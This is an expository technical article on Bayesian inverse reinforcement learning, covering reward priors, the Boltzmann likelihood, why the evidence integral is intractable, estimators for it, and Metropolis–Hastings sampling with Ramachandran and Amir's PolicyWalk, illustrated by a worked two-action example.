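# Markov chain Monte Carlo for posterior inference over reward functions, and its scalability limits

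## What is a posterior over reward functions?

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. It represents the goals as a reward function, which assigns each situation a number for how desirable it is. Most other methods return a single reward function, but this one returns a probability distribution over many. The analyst starts from a prior distribution, which encodes what seems plausible before seeing any behaviour, and updates it on the observed behaviour by Bayes' theorem. The result is the posterior over reward functions, or reward posterior. Except in a few special cases, this posterior has no exact formula. The standard approach is to sample from it with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through the space of reward functions that in the long run visits each one in proportion to its posterior probability. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement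 Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced the model and a sampler for it.

Researchers infer rewards because rewards are hard to write by hand. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging into heavy traffic. A designer might award a point for every action that brings the speeds of the merging car and its neighbour closer together. But a good merge also depends on the gap between the cars, and each added requirement means more tuning. Recordings of people merging are easier to obtain than a well-tuned reward.

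### Rewards, policies and Q-values

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of sequential choice. It has N states, k actions, transition probabilities T(s′ | s,a), a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. T(s′ | s,a) is the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The reward can depend on the state alone, on the state and the action, or on the next state as well. Ramachandran and Amir let it depend on the state alone, because behaviour usually carries little information about the worth of individual actions and they wanted to avoid overfitting. A reward function is then a list of N numbers, or a point in N-dimensional space. Later papers often give each state-action pair its own reward, so the list has N times k numbers.

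A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy is one that earns the highest expected discounted sum of rewards from every state. Every finite MDP has at least one optimal policy that involves no randomness, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, records. The quantity that matters most for what follows is the optimal Q-value, Q∗(s,a): the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

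Q∗(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s,a) max_a′ Q∗(s′,a′).

In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. Q∗ appears on both sides of the equation, so it can't be read directly from R. The usual method is to start from a guess and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until the values stop changing. The equation has only one solution, so any starting guess leads to the same Q∗. Computing Q-values from a reward function is the planning problem. Changing the reward at one state can change the Q-values of every state from which the agent might reach it, so planning has to treat the whole MDP at once.

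Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead observes an agent, conventionally called "the expert", and tries to infer the reward function it is pursuing. Stuart Russell posed the problem under this name in 1998. Control theorists had worked on essentially the same problem, which they called inverse optimal control, since Rudolf Kalman's 1964 paper.

### Why one reward function is too little

It is hard to identify a single correct reward function because any observed policy is optimal under a large set of them, a problem that Ng and Russell (2000) called degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The set even includes the function that is zero everywhere, since every policy is optimal under it.

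Ramachandran and Amir give an example in which at least three quite different reward functions explain the same behaviour. Their MDP has four states, s0 to s3, and two actions, and the expert takes action a1 everywhere. In s1, this action leads back to s1 with probability 0.4, to s2 with probability 0.3 and to s3 with probability 0.3. Every other move is deterministic. An observer sees a policy that keeps trying to return to s1. The high reward may be in s1, but it might equally be in s2 or s3, with s1 valuable only because a1 leads from there to the rewarding state with probability 0.3.

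As long as the learner only copies the expert in the same environment, it doesn't matter which reward function is right. But if the transitions change so that it is possible to stay in s2 forever, a learner that had concluded the reward comes from s2 would go there and stay, while one that had concluded it comes from s1 would avoid s2. A main reason for learning a reward function is to use it in new conditions, so the ambiguity causes problems in the very cases where the method should be useful.

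*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that several reward functions typically remain consistent with the data even when the data are infinite. A limited set of demonstrations adds further uncertainty (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). One response is to use a rule to select a single reward function. The best-known rules, according to Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, are maximum margin, which favours rewards that set the observed policy well apart from the alternatives, and maximum entropy. The Bayesian approach instead keeps all the candidates and assigns a probability to each.

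How much of that distribution one needs depends on the purpose. The mean is enough to find a policy that is good on average. Ramachandran and Amir define a policy's loss as the gap between its value and the best achievable value under the true reward. The best achievable value does not depend on the policy chosen, and the value of any fixed policy is linear in the rewards. A policy's value averaged over the posterior therefore equals its value under the mean reward function, so the optimal policy for the mean reward function has the lowest expected loss.

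The posterior mean is not enough when the learner has to be careful. A car that meets an unfamiliar object on the road should allow for unlikely reward functions under which hitting it is a disaster, while a vacuuming robot that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern can be less cautious. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) uses the spread of the posterior to set how cautious the learner is. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) uses the spread to choose which demonstration to request next.

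### The model, term by term

The posterior has three ingredients: a prior over rewards, a likelihood that links rewards to behaviour, and a normalising constant.

The prior, p(R), is a probability distribution over reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir mostly treat the rewards of different states as independent draws from one distribution, so p(R) is a product with one factor per state. When they know nothing about the task, they use a uniform distribution between −Rmax and Rmax. A prior centred on zero is better for the many problems in which most states have negligible rewards. A Gaussian prior gives a reward of r a density proportional to exp(−r²/2σ²), and a Laplace prior gives it one proportional to exp(−|r|/2σ), where σ sets the typical size of a reward. The Laplace density has a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails, so it favours reward functions with many entries near zero and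 a few large ones. For goal-reaching tasks, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the permitted range.

Assuming that rewards are independent between states is convenient, but it sometimes makes the inferred rewards less accurate. Ramachandran and Amir also tested their method on adventure games in which an agent explores a dungeon for treasure. In these games, states that differ in a single detail tend to have similar rewards. For example, once the agent has the treasure, it hardly matters whether a door is locked. A prior that correlated the rewards of neighbouring states recovered the rewards significantly better than the uniform and Gaussian priors did.

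A method that returns a single reward function still involves a choice of prior. Ramachandran and Amir proved that when the expert is optimal and the learner knows the expert's whole policy, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the reward function at the peak of the posterior under a Laplace prior. They prefer to use the posterior mean, because the posterior in IRL typically has several peaks and any one of them represents the rest poorly.

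The likelihood, p(D | R), is the probability of the observed data D if R were the true reward. An expert who never erred would always choose an action with the highest Q-value, and a single slip would then rule out the true reward altogether. The usual model is more forgiving. It makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its Q-value:

p(a | s,R) = exp(β Q∗(s,a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q∗(s,a′)).

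This is the Boltzmann likelihood, and β is the rationality coefficient (some papers write α or c). At β = 0 the expert acts at random, and as β goes to infinity the expert becomes optimal. In between, one action is exp(β times the difference in their Q-values) times as likely as another. If an action's Q-value is higher by 2, it is about 7.4 times as likely as the other when β = 1, and about 2.7 times as likely when β = 0.5.

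β has no meaning apart from the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every Q-value by ten, and dividing β by ten at the same time leaves the likelihood exactly as it was. It is the prior that fixes the units, and most authors then treat β as known.

The sum in the denominator runs over the k actions available in the state and makes their probabilities add up to one. It changes with R because it contains Q-values. Ramachandran and Amir write it as a constant and absorb it into a single overall factor in their formula for the posterior, which is exact only if the sum is the same for every reward function. Later papers, including those by Bajgar and colleagues, write it out in full. The denominator also prevents the all-zero reward from being a universal explanation. If every reward is zero, every Q-value is zero and each action has probability 1/k, whereas a reward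 function under which the expert's choices were clearly the best gives them a higher probability.

For a whole set of demonstrations, the likelihood is the product of the probabilities of the single choices:

p(D | R) = product over all (s,a) in D of p(a | s,R).

The full probability of the data also includes the probability of each state the expert landed in. These probabilities depend on T but not on R, so they contribute the same factor to the numerator and denominator of Bayes' theorem and cancel.

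Bayes' theorem then combines the pieces:

p(R | D) = p(D | R) p(R) / p(D).

The term p(D), called the evidence, is the probability of the data averaged over all reward functions under the prior. This average is a sum if the candidate rewards form a finite list and an integral if they vary continuously. Because p(D) is the same for every R, it does not affect the ratio of two reward functions' posterior probabilities. It is needed to calculate the posterior probability of any single reward function, but computing it requires evaluating the likelihood for every candidate, which quickly becomes infeasible as the number of candidates grows.

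### What the model takes for granted

The learner needs the transition probabilities to solve the Bellman equation for a proposed reward. Ramachandran and Amir assume that these probabilities are given. Some later methods use observed transitions instead, which introduces a further approximation.

The other assumptions concern the expert. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert tries to maximise total reward and does not, for example, take odd actions to explore. They also assume a stationary policy, which does not change over time or react to earlier steps. Someone who is still learning the task during the recording violates this assumption. Lastly, the product form of the likelihood requires the actions to be independent given the Q-values, so that a mistake at one step does not make a mistake at the next more likely. A distracted driver violates this by making several poor choices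 in a row because of a single lapse. The formula counts each choice as separate evidence about the driver's preferences, so the posterior is narrower than it should be.

Some evidence suggests that mild departures from the Boltzmann formula do little harm. Ramachandran and Amir tested their method, with a uniform prior, on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and rewards drawn from a Gaussian. Neither of their simulated experts was designed to follow the formula. One was a learning program stopped somewhat short of the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The inferred rewards were still closer to the true ones than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the resulting policies lost less value. But both experts were close to optimal, so the result is weak evidence about people whose errors run consistently in one direction. For such cases, the framework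 allows a different likelihood without changing the prior or Bayes' theorem. Bajgar and colleagues list several, including one for an expert who acts rationally apart from rare lapses and others for specific kinds of irrationality.

### A two-action example

A very small example with all these parts has one state and two actions, either of which ends the episode. Action 1 gives a reward of r1 and action 2 gives a reward of r2. Under the prior, the two rewards are independent and each is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, so each of the nine possible reward functions has probability 1/9. The rationality coefficient β is 1. The expert faces the choice three times and picks action 2 every time.

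Nothing follows either action, so the second term of the Bellman equation vanishes and the Q-values are simply r1 and r2. Planning takes no work at all here, which is the one respect in which the example is quite unlike a real problem. The probability that the expert picks action 2 on a single occasion is

exp(r2) / (exp(r1) + exp(r2)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r2 − r1))) = sigmoid(r2 − r1),

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 as x increases. Only the difference between the two rewards enters. The three choices are independent given the rewards, so the likelihood of the data is

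p(D | R) = sigmoid(r2 − r1)³.

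## Why can the evidence not be computed beyond small state spaces?

The evidence for the two-action example is a sum of nine terms, one for each reward function. Because the likelihood depends only on r2 − r1, the terms take just five different values:

| r2 − r1 | Reward functions with this difference | Likelihood of each | Posterior probability of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.683 | 0.363 |
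| 1 | 2 | 0.391 | 0.208 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.125 | 0.066 |
| −1 | 2 | 0.019 | 0.010 |
| −2 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

The nine likelihoods add up to 1.880. Each reward function has a prior probability of 1/9, so the evidence is 1.880/9 = 0.209. The reward function with r1 = −1 and r2 = 1 has a posterior probability of (0.683/9)/0.209 = 0.363, up from 0.111 before the data. It is now the most probable of the nine, but the probability that the two actions are equally good is still about 0.2.

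### How the sum grows

When rewards vary continuously, the sum becomes an integral over all reward vectors:

p(D) = ∫ p(D | R) p(R) dR = ∫ … ∫ p(D | r1, …, rN) p(r1, …, rN) dr1 … drN.

The direct way to compute the evidence is to lay a grid over the space of reward vectors and add up the likelihood times the prior at every grid point. With ten levels for each state's reward, even an MDP on a 3-by-3 board, which has 9 states, needs 10^9 grid points, and one on a 4-by-4 board, which has 16 states, needs 10^16. Each grid point is a different reward function, so it requires solving a separate planning problem. At one millisecond per planning problem, the 9-state integral takes about 12 days and the 16-state integral about 300,000 years. A computer a thousand times as fast could handle only three more states in the same time.

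The same problem affects any integral over many variables. *Nested Sampling for physical scientists* (Ashton, Bernstein and colleagues, 2022) notes that the computation needed to divide a space into small cubes grows exponentially with its dimension. Ten levels may also be too coarse if the posterior is narrow, and doubling the number of levels multiplies the work for 9 states by 512.

A short list of candidate rewards avoids the problem. *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013) works with a finite set of rewards and computes the posterior probability of each by an ordinary Bayesian update, as in the table above. But the analyst must be able to write a list that includes the true reward or one close to it.

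### Why no formula replaces the grid

Some high-dimensional integrals can be solved exactly. If the prior is Gaussian and the data are linear measurements with Gaussian noise, the posterior is also Gaussian and the evidence has a simple formula. A prior is conjugate to the likelihood when the posterior has the same form as the prior. In reward inference, computing the probability of an action from the reward function takes two operations, and each of them rules out an exact solution of this kind.

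One obstacle is the maximisation in the Bellman equation. The value of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of the N rewards, with weights that depend on how often and how soon the policy visits each state. The optimal Q-value is the largest of these sums over all policies. A deterministic policy picks one of k actions in each of N states, so there are k^N deterministic policies. With 4 actions, there are 4^9 = 262,144 policies for 9 states and about 4.3 billion for 16. As the rewards change, Q∗ follows one linear function until a different policy becomes optimal, and then its slope changes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes a proof that optimal value is piecewise linear in the reward function. An exact integral would have to treat each piece separately, and there may be as many pieces as policies.

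The other operation is the softmax, the ratio of exponentials in the Boltzmann likelihood. Even within a single piece, where Q∗ is linear, no standard prior is conjugate to this likelihood. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar and colleagues tried to simplify the problem by putting a Gaussian distribution on the Q-values directly. They still had to approximate twice, because the average of a softmax over Gaussian Q-values has no known closed form and the maximum of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian.

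In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) write the denominator of the posterior as an integral over both reward functions and policies, and call it "still not computable". Ramachandran and Amir report that even the posterior mean is hard to derive analytically, including for the simplest prior, the uniform one.

Assuming a perfect expert removes the softmax, but the evidence is still hard to compute. Each observed action then puts linear constraints on the rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) shows that, with a Gaussian prior, the posterior is a Gaussian truncated by these constraints, and that finding its highest point is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve. The evidence is the prior probability that a random reward function satisfies all the constraints, which is still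 an integral over many dimensions and generally has no closed form.

A common approximation is to find the highest point of the posterior, fit a Gaussian around it and use the Gaussian's known integral. This can be very inaccurate if the posterior has several peaks, as it typically does in IRL. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an expert who follows a softened version of the optimal policy, and shows that if the transitions are deterministic, the negative log-likelihood is convex in the reward, so the likelihood has no separate peaks. Convexity can fail with random transitions, and the paper constructs an MDP in which two reward functions both fit the data better than the one halfway between them.

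### Averaging over draws from the prior

The evidence is the mean likelihood under the prior, so one can estimate it by drawing reward functions from the prior and averaging their likelihoods. This estimate needs no grid and is correct on average for any number of draws, but almost all the draws have likelihoods too small to contribute much to the mean.

Suppose the data halve the plausible range of each of N rewards. A draw from the prior lands in the plausible half for every reward with probability 2^−N. That is 1 in 512 for 9 states, 1 in 65,536 for 16 states and about 1 in 10^30 for 100 states. With 16 states and 1,000 draws, there is a 98.5% chance that no draw lands in the plausible region, and the estimate of the evidence is then far too low. If one draw does land there, the estimate is about 65 times too high. These errors average out only over many repetitions, so a single run is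 unreliable.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) generalize this argument in *The sample size required in importance sampling*. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the posterior and the prior, which is the posterior average of ln(posterior density / prior density), measures how far the data have narrowed the distribution. They prove that, under a condition that often holds in large problems, about exp(KL) draws are necessary and sufficient. With far fewer, the estimated evidence will probably be too low.

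*Nested sampling statistical errors* (2022) shows that the KL divergence is −ln ε for a flat prior and a likelihood that is zero outside a fraction ε of the space. With ε = 2^−N, the divergence is N ln 2, so exp(KL) is 2^N, which matches the count above. In the two-action example, the KL divergence is only 0.53 and exp(KL) is 1.7, so draws from the prior work well.

Chatterjee and Diaconis also warn against judging convergence by the variance of the sampled values. If every draw has missed the plausible region, the likelihoods may all be similarly small, so the estimate looks stable even though it is wrong.

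More data make the evidence harder to estimate because they narrow the posterior. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) analyses how many draws importance sampling needs as the observation noise falls, the prior widens or the dimension rises. A larger β or a longer demonstration has much the same effect as less noise.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, tried the method on reward functions, drawing rewards and rationality coefficients from the prior and weighting each draw by its likelihood. They tested it on a chain of just 5 states. At first it did only slightly worse than a single MCMC chain. In a further test with longer demonstrations, they found it "very inefficient", and it converged much more slowly than an alternative that drew policies from a distribution already updated on the data. They measured the quality of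 the resulting policies and did not estimate the evidence, but the method was inefficient for the reason described here, that few draws from the prior fit a long demonstration.

### Reward parameters and states

In all these examples each state has its own reward, so the number of unknown rewards equals the number of states. The number of unknown rewards sets the dimension of the integral, and therefore the number of planning problems to solve, while the number of states determines how long each problem takes.

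They come apart when the reward is a weighted sum of features:

R(s) = w1 φ1(s) + … + wd φd(s),

where each φ is a known property of the state and only the d weights are unknown. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) notes that a separate reward for every state-action pair is the special case with one feature per pair. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) samples the weights and solves the MDP once for each sampled set.

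For the merging car, the features might be the difference in speed and the gap to the next vehicle. Two weights with ten levels each give 100 planning problems, and three weights give 1,000. Even if the MDP is so large that each problem takes ten seconds, solving all 1,000 takes under three hours. By contrast, a 9-state MDP with 4 actions and a separate reward for each state-action pair has 36 unknowns and a grid of 10^36 points. The evidence therefore becomes infeasible to compute when the reward function has many free parameters, most commonly because every state has its own reward, and a large state space alone does not make it infeasible.

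Using features restricts every candidate reward to a weighted sum of them. If the driver also cares about something that no feature measures, the posterior includes only wrong reward functions. The analyst may then want to compare several feature sets, and the evidence itself matters for that comparison.

### When the evidence itself is wanted

MCMC and most uses of the reward posterior don't require the evidence. Analysts need it to compare whole models, such as two that differ in their feature sets, priors or theories of how the expert chooses. The ratio of the two models' evidence is the Bayes factor, and multiplying their prior odds by it gives their posterior odds.

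In the two-action example, we can compare the Boltzmann expert with β = 1 to an expert who picks at random. The random expert makes the observed choices with probability (1/2)³ = 0.125, whatever the rewards are. The Bayes factor is 0.209/0.125 = 1.67, a slight preference for the Boltzmann expert. Comparing only the best fits would give a ratio of 0.683/0.125 = 5.5. The Bayes factor is smaller because the evidence averages the likelihood over the prior, including reward functions under which the Boltzmann expert would probably have chosen differently. A more flexible model's good fits therefore raise its evidence only in proportion to their prior probability.

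The averaging also makes the evidence sensitive to the prior. Ashton and colleagues observe that the evidence may depend strongly on the size of the prior, while the posterior usually depends only weakly on the prior's shape. In many problems a wider prior lowers the evidence, because the added region fits the data badly. With rewards, a wider prior can raise it. If each reward in the example were −2, 0 or 2, the evidence would rise from 0.209 to 0.299, because larger differences between rewards make three identical choices more probable on average. Anyone comparing feature sets therefore has to choose the scale of the weights first, or the result may reflect the scale more than the features.

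An improper prior, one that doesn't integrate to a finite number, makes the comparison impossible. For cases where the analyst doesn't want to set a maximum reward, Ramachandran and Amir suggest an improper prior that gives equal density to every vector of real numbers. But adding the same constant to every reward shifts all the Q-values equally and leaves the Boltzmann probabilities unchanged. The likelihood is therefore constant along an infinitely long line and its integral is infinite, so there is no evidence to compare and, strictly speaking, no posterior. *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* (Llorente, Martino and colleagues, 2020) reviews the difficulties with improper priors and some possible remedies.

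### Three ways to estimate it

Several methods estimate the evidence without a grid and with far fewer draws than sampling from the prior would take, but they still require a lot of computation. According to *Likelihood Level Adapted Estimation of Marginal Likelihood for Bayesian Model Selection* (2025), estimating the evidence accurately is the main computational effort in Bayesian model selection, because it takes many runs of the model that predicts the data. In IRL, each run requires solving a planning problem.

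Thermodynamic integration moves gradually from the prior to the posterior. It uses a series of distributions proportional to p(D | R)^t p(R), where t = 0 gives the prior and t = 1 the posterior. *Comparing Short Gamma-Ray Burst Jet Structure Models* (2019) sets out the method for comparing astrophysical models. The derivative of the log normalising constant with respect to t is the average log-likelihood under the distribution at t. At t = 0 the constant is 1, so

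ln p(D) = ∫ from 0 to 1 of E_t[ln p(D | R)] dt.

The integral over N dimensions is now an integral over t alone, and MCMC can estimate the average at each value of t. In the two-action example, the exact averages are −2.53 at t = 0, −1.46 at t = 0.5 and −1.03 at t = 1. Joining these three points with straight lines gives an evidence of 0.198, and using only the two endpoints gives 0.169. The true value is 0.209. A real application might use twenty values of t, which would require twenty MCMC runs instead of the one needed for the posterior alone.

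The estimate is noisiest near the prior, where the draws include reward functions that fit very badly. *Targeting Bayes factors with direct-path non-equilibrium thermodynamic integration* (Grzegorczyk, Aderhold and Husmeier, 2017) avoids that region by moving directly from one model's posterior to the other's, which gives the Bayes factor without computing either model's evidence. *Adaptive Model-Switch Thermodynamic Integration* (Malnati, Kralj and Olum, 2026) places more samples at the values of t where earlier samples varied most. In a toy model, this reduced the spread of the estimated Bayes factor by a factor of 2.7, but it doesn't change how the amount of computation grows with the number of rewards.

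Bridge sampling uses draws from two distributions, such as the posteriors under two expert models with the same reward parameters. Let q1 and q2 be the likelihood times the prior under each model, and let the bridge function h be a positive function of the reward. The Bayes factor is then the average of h·q1 over draws from the second posterior, divided by the average of h·q2 over draws from the first. The best h depends on the Bayes factor, so the method starts from a guess and refines it repeatedly, as *Insufficient Gibbs Sampling* (2023) explains. It requires good MCMC samples from both posteriors, which must overlap. If they barely overlap, both averages depend on a few extreme draws.

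Nested sampling starts with n reward functions drawn from the prior. At each step it removes the one with the lowest likelihood and replaces it with a new draw from the prior that has a higher likelihood. Each step multiplies the remaining share of the prior by about exp(−1/n). The evidence is the sum, over all removed points, of the likelihood times the share of the prior removed with each point. Ashton and colleagues give the number of steps needed to reach the bulk of the posterior as about n times the KL divergence, and the error in ln p(D) as about √(KL/n).

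If the data halve the range of each of 100 rewards, the KL divergence is 69. Estimating ln p(D) with an error of 0.1 then requires about 7,000 live points and 480,000 replacements, whereas averaging over the prior would require some 10^30 draws. For a fixed error, the number of replacements grows only with the square of the KL divergence.

*Estimating the evidence* (2011) identifies finding each replacement as the method's main computational burden. Ashton and colleagues describe two approaches. The first fits a simple shape around the live points and draws from inside it, which is practical up to about 20 dimensions. The second, used in higher dimensions, moves an existing live point by a short random walk, and the better walks need a number of steps roughly proportional to the dimension. With 100 steps per replacement, the example requires solving 48 million planning problems, which takes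 about 13 hours at a millisecond each.

*Accelerated nested sampling with posterior repartitioning and β-flows for gravitational waves* (2024) traces the running time of nested sampling to the number of live points, the KL divergence between posterior and prior, the number of likelihood evaluations per replacement and the time per evaluation. In IRL, the time per evaluation is the planning time, so the total running time grows in proportion to it. Nested sampling can also miss a narrow peak if no live point falls inside it, which is a risk for posteriors with several peaks.

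No published work on IRL appears to use any of these three methods, although the econometric literature on similar models of sequential choice may contain examples. Researchers choosing between feature sets use criteria that require less computation. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) scores each candidate feature with an F-statistic, a standard measure of how strongly two variables are related, and keeps the features with the highest scores. The computation grows linearly with the number of features. But the F-statistic is calculated for one feature at a time, whereas the evidence is calculated for the whole set, so this method can miss a feature that matters only in combination with others.

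## How does MCMC sample rewards without the evidence?

MCMC doesn't need the evidence because it uses only the ratio of two reward functions' posterior probabilities, and the evidence cancels in that ratio. At each step, the sampler proposes a new reward function and either moves to it or stays at the current one. With a suitable rule for accepting proposals, the sampler visits reward functions in proportion to their posterior probabilities.

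### The acceptance rule

Let q(R→R′) be the probability of proposing R′ when the chain is at R, and let A(R→R′) be the probability of accepting that proposal. The chain satisfies detailed balance if, for every pair of reward functions,

p(R | D) q(R→R′) A(R→R′) = p(R′ | D) q(R′→R) A(R′→R).

For a chain that already follows the posterior, the left side is the rate of moves from R to R′ and the right side is the rate of moves back. If the two rates match for every pair, each reward function gains as much probability as it loses at every step, so the chain continues to follow the posterior. To converge to the posterior from any starting point, the chain must also be able to reach every reward function with positive posterior probability and must not run in a fixed cycle.

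Rearranging the condition and inserting Bayes' theorem gives the rule:

A(R→R′) / A(R′→R)

= [p(R′ | D) q(R′→R)] / [p(R | D) q(R→R′)]

= [(p(D | R′) p(R′) / p(D)) q(R′→R)] / [(p(D | R) p(R) / p(D)) q(R→R′)]

= [p(D | R′) p(R′) q(R′→R)] / [p(D | R) p(R) q(R→R′)].

The evidence p(D) is in both the numerator and denominator of the main fraction in the third line, so it cancels in the fourth. Every remaining term is computable for a given pair of reward functions.

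The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm accepts a proposed move with probability min(1, ratio), where the ratio is the expression on the fourth line. If the ratio is 3, the chain always accepts the move to R′ and accepts the move back with probability 1/3. Acceptance probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 would also satisfy detailed balance, but the chain would stay at the same reward function more often. The derivation in *Physical modelling of galaxy clusters and Bayesian inference in astrophysics* (2019) implies that no other rule that satisfies detailed balance accepts any move more often.

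Many samplers use symmetric proposals, for which q(R→R′) = q(R′→R). The q terms then also cancel, and the ratio is the likelihood times the prior at R′ divided by the same product at R. This special case is the Metropolis algorithm, which *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) sets out step by step. Under the general rule, the analyst can choose almost any proposal. According to *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024), the algorithm doesn't parallelise naturally, since each step starts where the previous one ended.

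### One step in the two-action example

In the two-action example, a simple proposal picks one of the two rewards at random and raises or lowers it by 1, so each of the four changes has probability 1/4. The prior is zero outside the range from −1 to 1, so the chain stays where it is if the change would take a reward out of that range.

Suppose the chain is at r1 = 0, r2 = 0, where the likelihood is 0.125, and the sampler proposes a move to r1 = 0, r2 = 1, where the likelihood is 0.391. The prior is the same at both points, so the posterior ratio is 0.391/0.125 = 3.1, and the sampler always accepts the move. For the reverse move the ratio is 0.32, so the sampler draws a random number between 0 and 1 and accepts if the number is below 0.32.

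Moves between (0,0) and (0,1) balance under the exact posterior probabilities, 0.066 and 0.208. Moves from (0,0) to (0,1) occur at a rate of 0.066 × 1/4 × 1, and moves back at a rate of 0.208 × 1/4 × 0.32, both about 0.017 per step. The sampler used only the two likelihoods, not the 1.880 that normalised the table.

### From a chain to a posterior mean

After M steps the chain has produced a list of reward functions R1, …, RM, and their average estimates the posterior mean:

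E[R | D] ≈ (R1 + … + RM) / M.

In the example, the exact posterior means are −0.56 for r1 and 0.56 for r2, and the averages over a long chain approach these values. The same samples can be used to estimate other quantities, such as the posterior probability that action 2 is better than action 1. This probability is 0.78, so about 78% of the samples in a long run have r2 above r1.

When the chain rejects a proposal, it adds the current reward function to the list again. At the most probable point, r1 = −1 and r2 = 1, the chain rejects the half of proposals that fall outside the permitted range and accepts the rest with probability 0.57. It therefore stays for 3.5 steps on average each time it arrives. Deleting the repeats would give this point too little weight.

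These repeats are one reason M steps of a chain usually give less information than M independent draws. Another is that even when the chain accepts a move, the new reward function is close to the old one. Bajgar and colleagues point out that when proposals are random jumps, the chain rejects most large jumps, while small ones produce highly correlated samples.

Early samples can distort an average if the chain starts in an improbable region. For example, a chain that starts at r1 = 1, r2 = −1 begins with a reward function whose posterior probability is only 0.001. This one sample lowers an average of r2 over ten samples by 0.16, but has a negligible effect on an average over 10,000. In large problems the chain may spend hundreds or thousands of steps in improbable regions, so analysts discard an initial stretch, called the burn-in. *Incorporating additional evidence as prior information to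 resolve non-identifiability* (2024), a tutorial on disease models, takes its samples only after the chain has converged.

Chain length, burn-in and thinning vary widely in reward inference. Brown and Niekum, in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran 10,000 steps, discarded the first 100 and kept every 20th sample, which left 495. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis also used 10,000 samples, but with a burn-in of 2,000. For active learning, Bajgar and colleagues discarded 100 steps, then drew 200, 500 or 1,000 samples, depending on the environment, and kept every second one. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports 200 samples, generally cut to 50. The last two papers used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which makes longer moves than a random walk, so their sample counts are not comparable with those of a random walk.

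Thinning, which keeps only some of the samples, does not make a run's average more accurate, because it discards information. It helps when each retained sample needs a lot of further computation, or when a later formula assumes independent samples. For example, Brown and Niekum's confidence bound on how badly a policy might perform assumes independence because it treats the number of samples below a given loss as a binomial variable.

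### PolicyWalk, line by line

Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, adapts GridWalk, a random walk on a grid from Vempala's 2005 survey of geometric random walks. GridWalk on its own would require solving a planning problem for every proposed reward vector. PolicyWalk stores the current optimal policy with the current reward vector and replans only when necessary. Its steps are as follows.

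1. Pick a random reward vector R from a grid with spacing δ. Each state has its own reward, so the grid has N dimensions.

2. Find the optimal policy π for R by policy iteration. This method computes the values of a policy, switches each state to the action with the highest Q-value under those values, and repeats until no state switches.

3. Pick a new vector R̃ uniformly from the neighbours of R. A neighbour differs from R by δ in the reward of a single state, so there are 2N of them.

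4. Compute the Q-values of the old policy π under the new rewards R̃, for every state and action. With the policy fixed, the Bellman equation contains no maximisation, and the Q-values are linear in the rewards.

5. Check whether any action in any state now has a higher Q-value than the action π takes there. If none does, π is still optimal and the Q-values from step 4 are already the optimal ones. If one does, run policy iteration again, starting from π, to get a new optimal policy π̃. The two policies usually differ only slightly, so a few rounds are enough.

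6. Accept R̃ with probability min(1, ratio), where the ratio is the posterior density at R̃ divided by the density at R. After an acceptance, R̃ and its optimal policy become the current pair. After a rejection, R and π stay. Return to step 3.

The check in step 5 is exact because a policy is optimal if and only if no single action improves on it in any state. PolicyWalk therefore accepts each proposal with the same probability as a sampler that plans from scratch every time, so it saves computation without losing accuracy. The published listing has no stopping rule and returns only the last R, so anyone who wants the mean has to record R after every pass.

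If the prior has limits and the sampler picks only among neighbours inside them, a corner point of the grid has fewer neighbours than a central one, so the proposals are no longer symmetric and the q terms must go back into the ratio. In the two-action example, leaving them out would lower the share of samples at the most probable reward function from 0.363 to 0.283. Counting a proposal outside the limits as a rejection avoids the problem.

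A more serious problem with the likelihood in step 6 is that Ramachandran and Amir's formula treats the softmax denominators as a constant. Unlike the evidence, these denominators do not cancel from the ratio. A sampler that left them out would use only exp(β times the sum of the observed actions' optimal Q-values), and its ratio for the move from (0,0) to (0,1) would be exp(3) = 20.1 instead of 3.1. The formula would also contain only r2, the reward of the chosen action, so the data would provide no information about r1.

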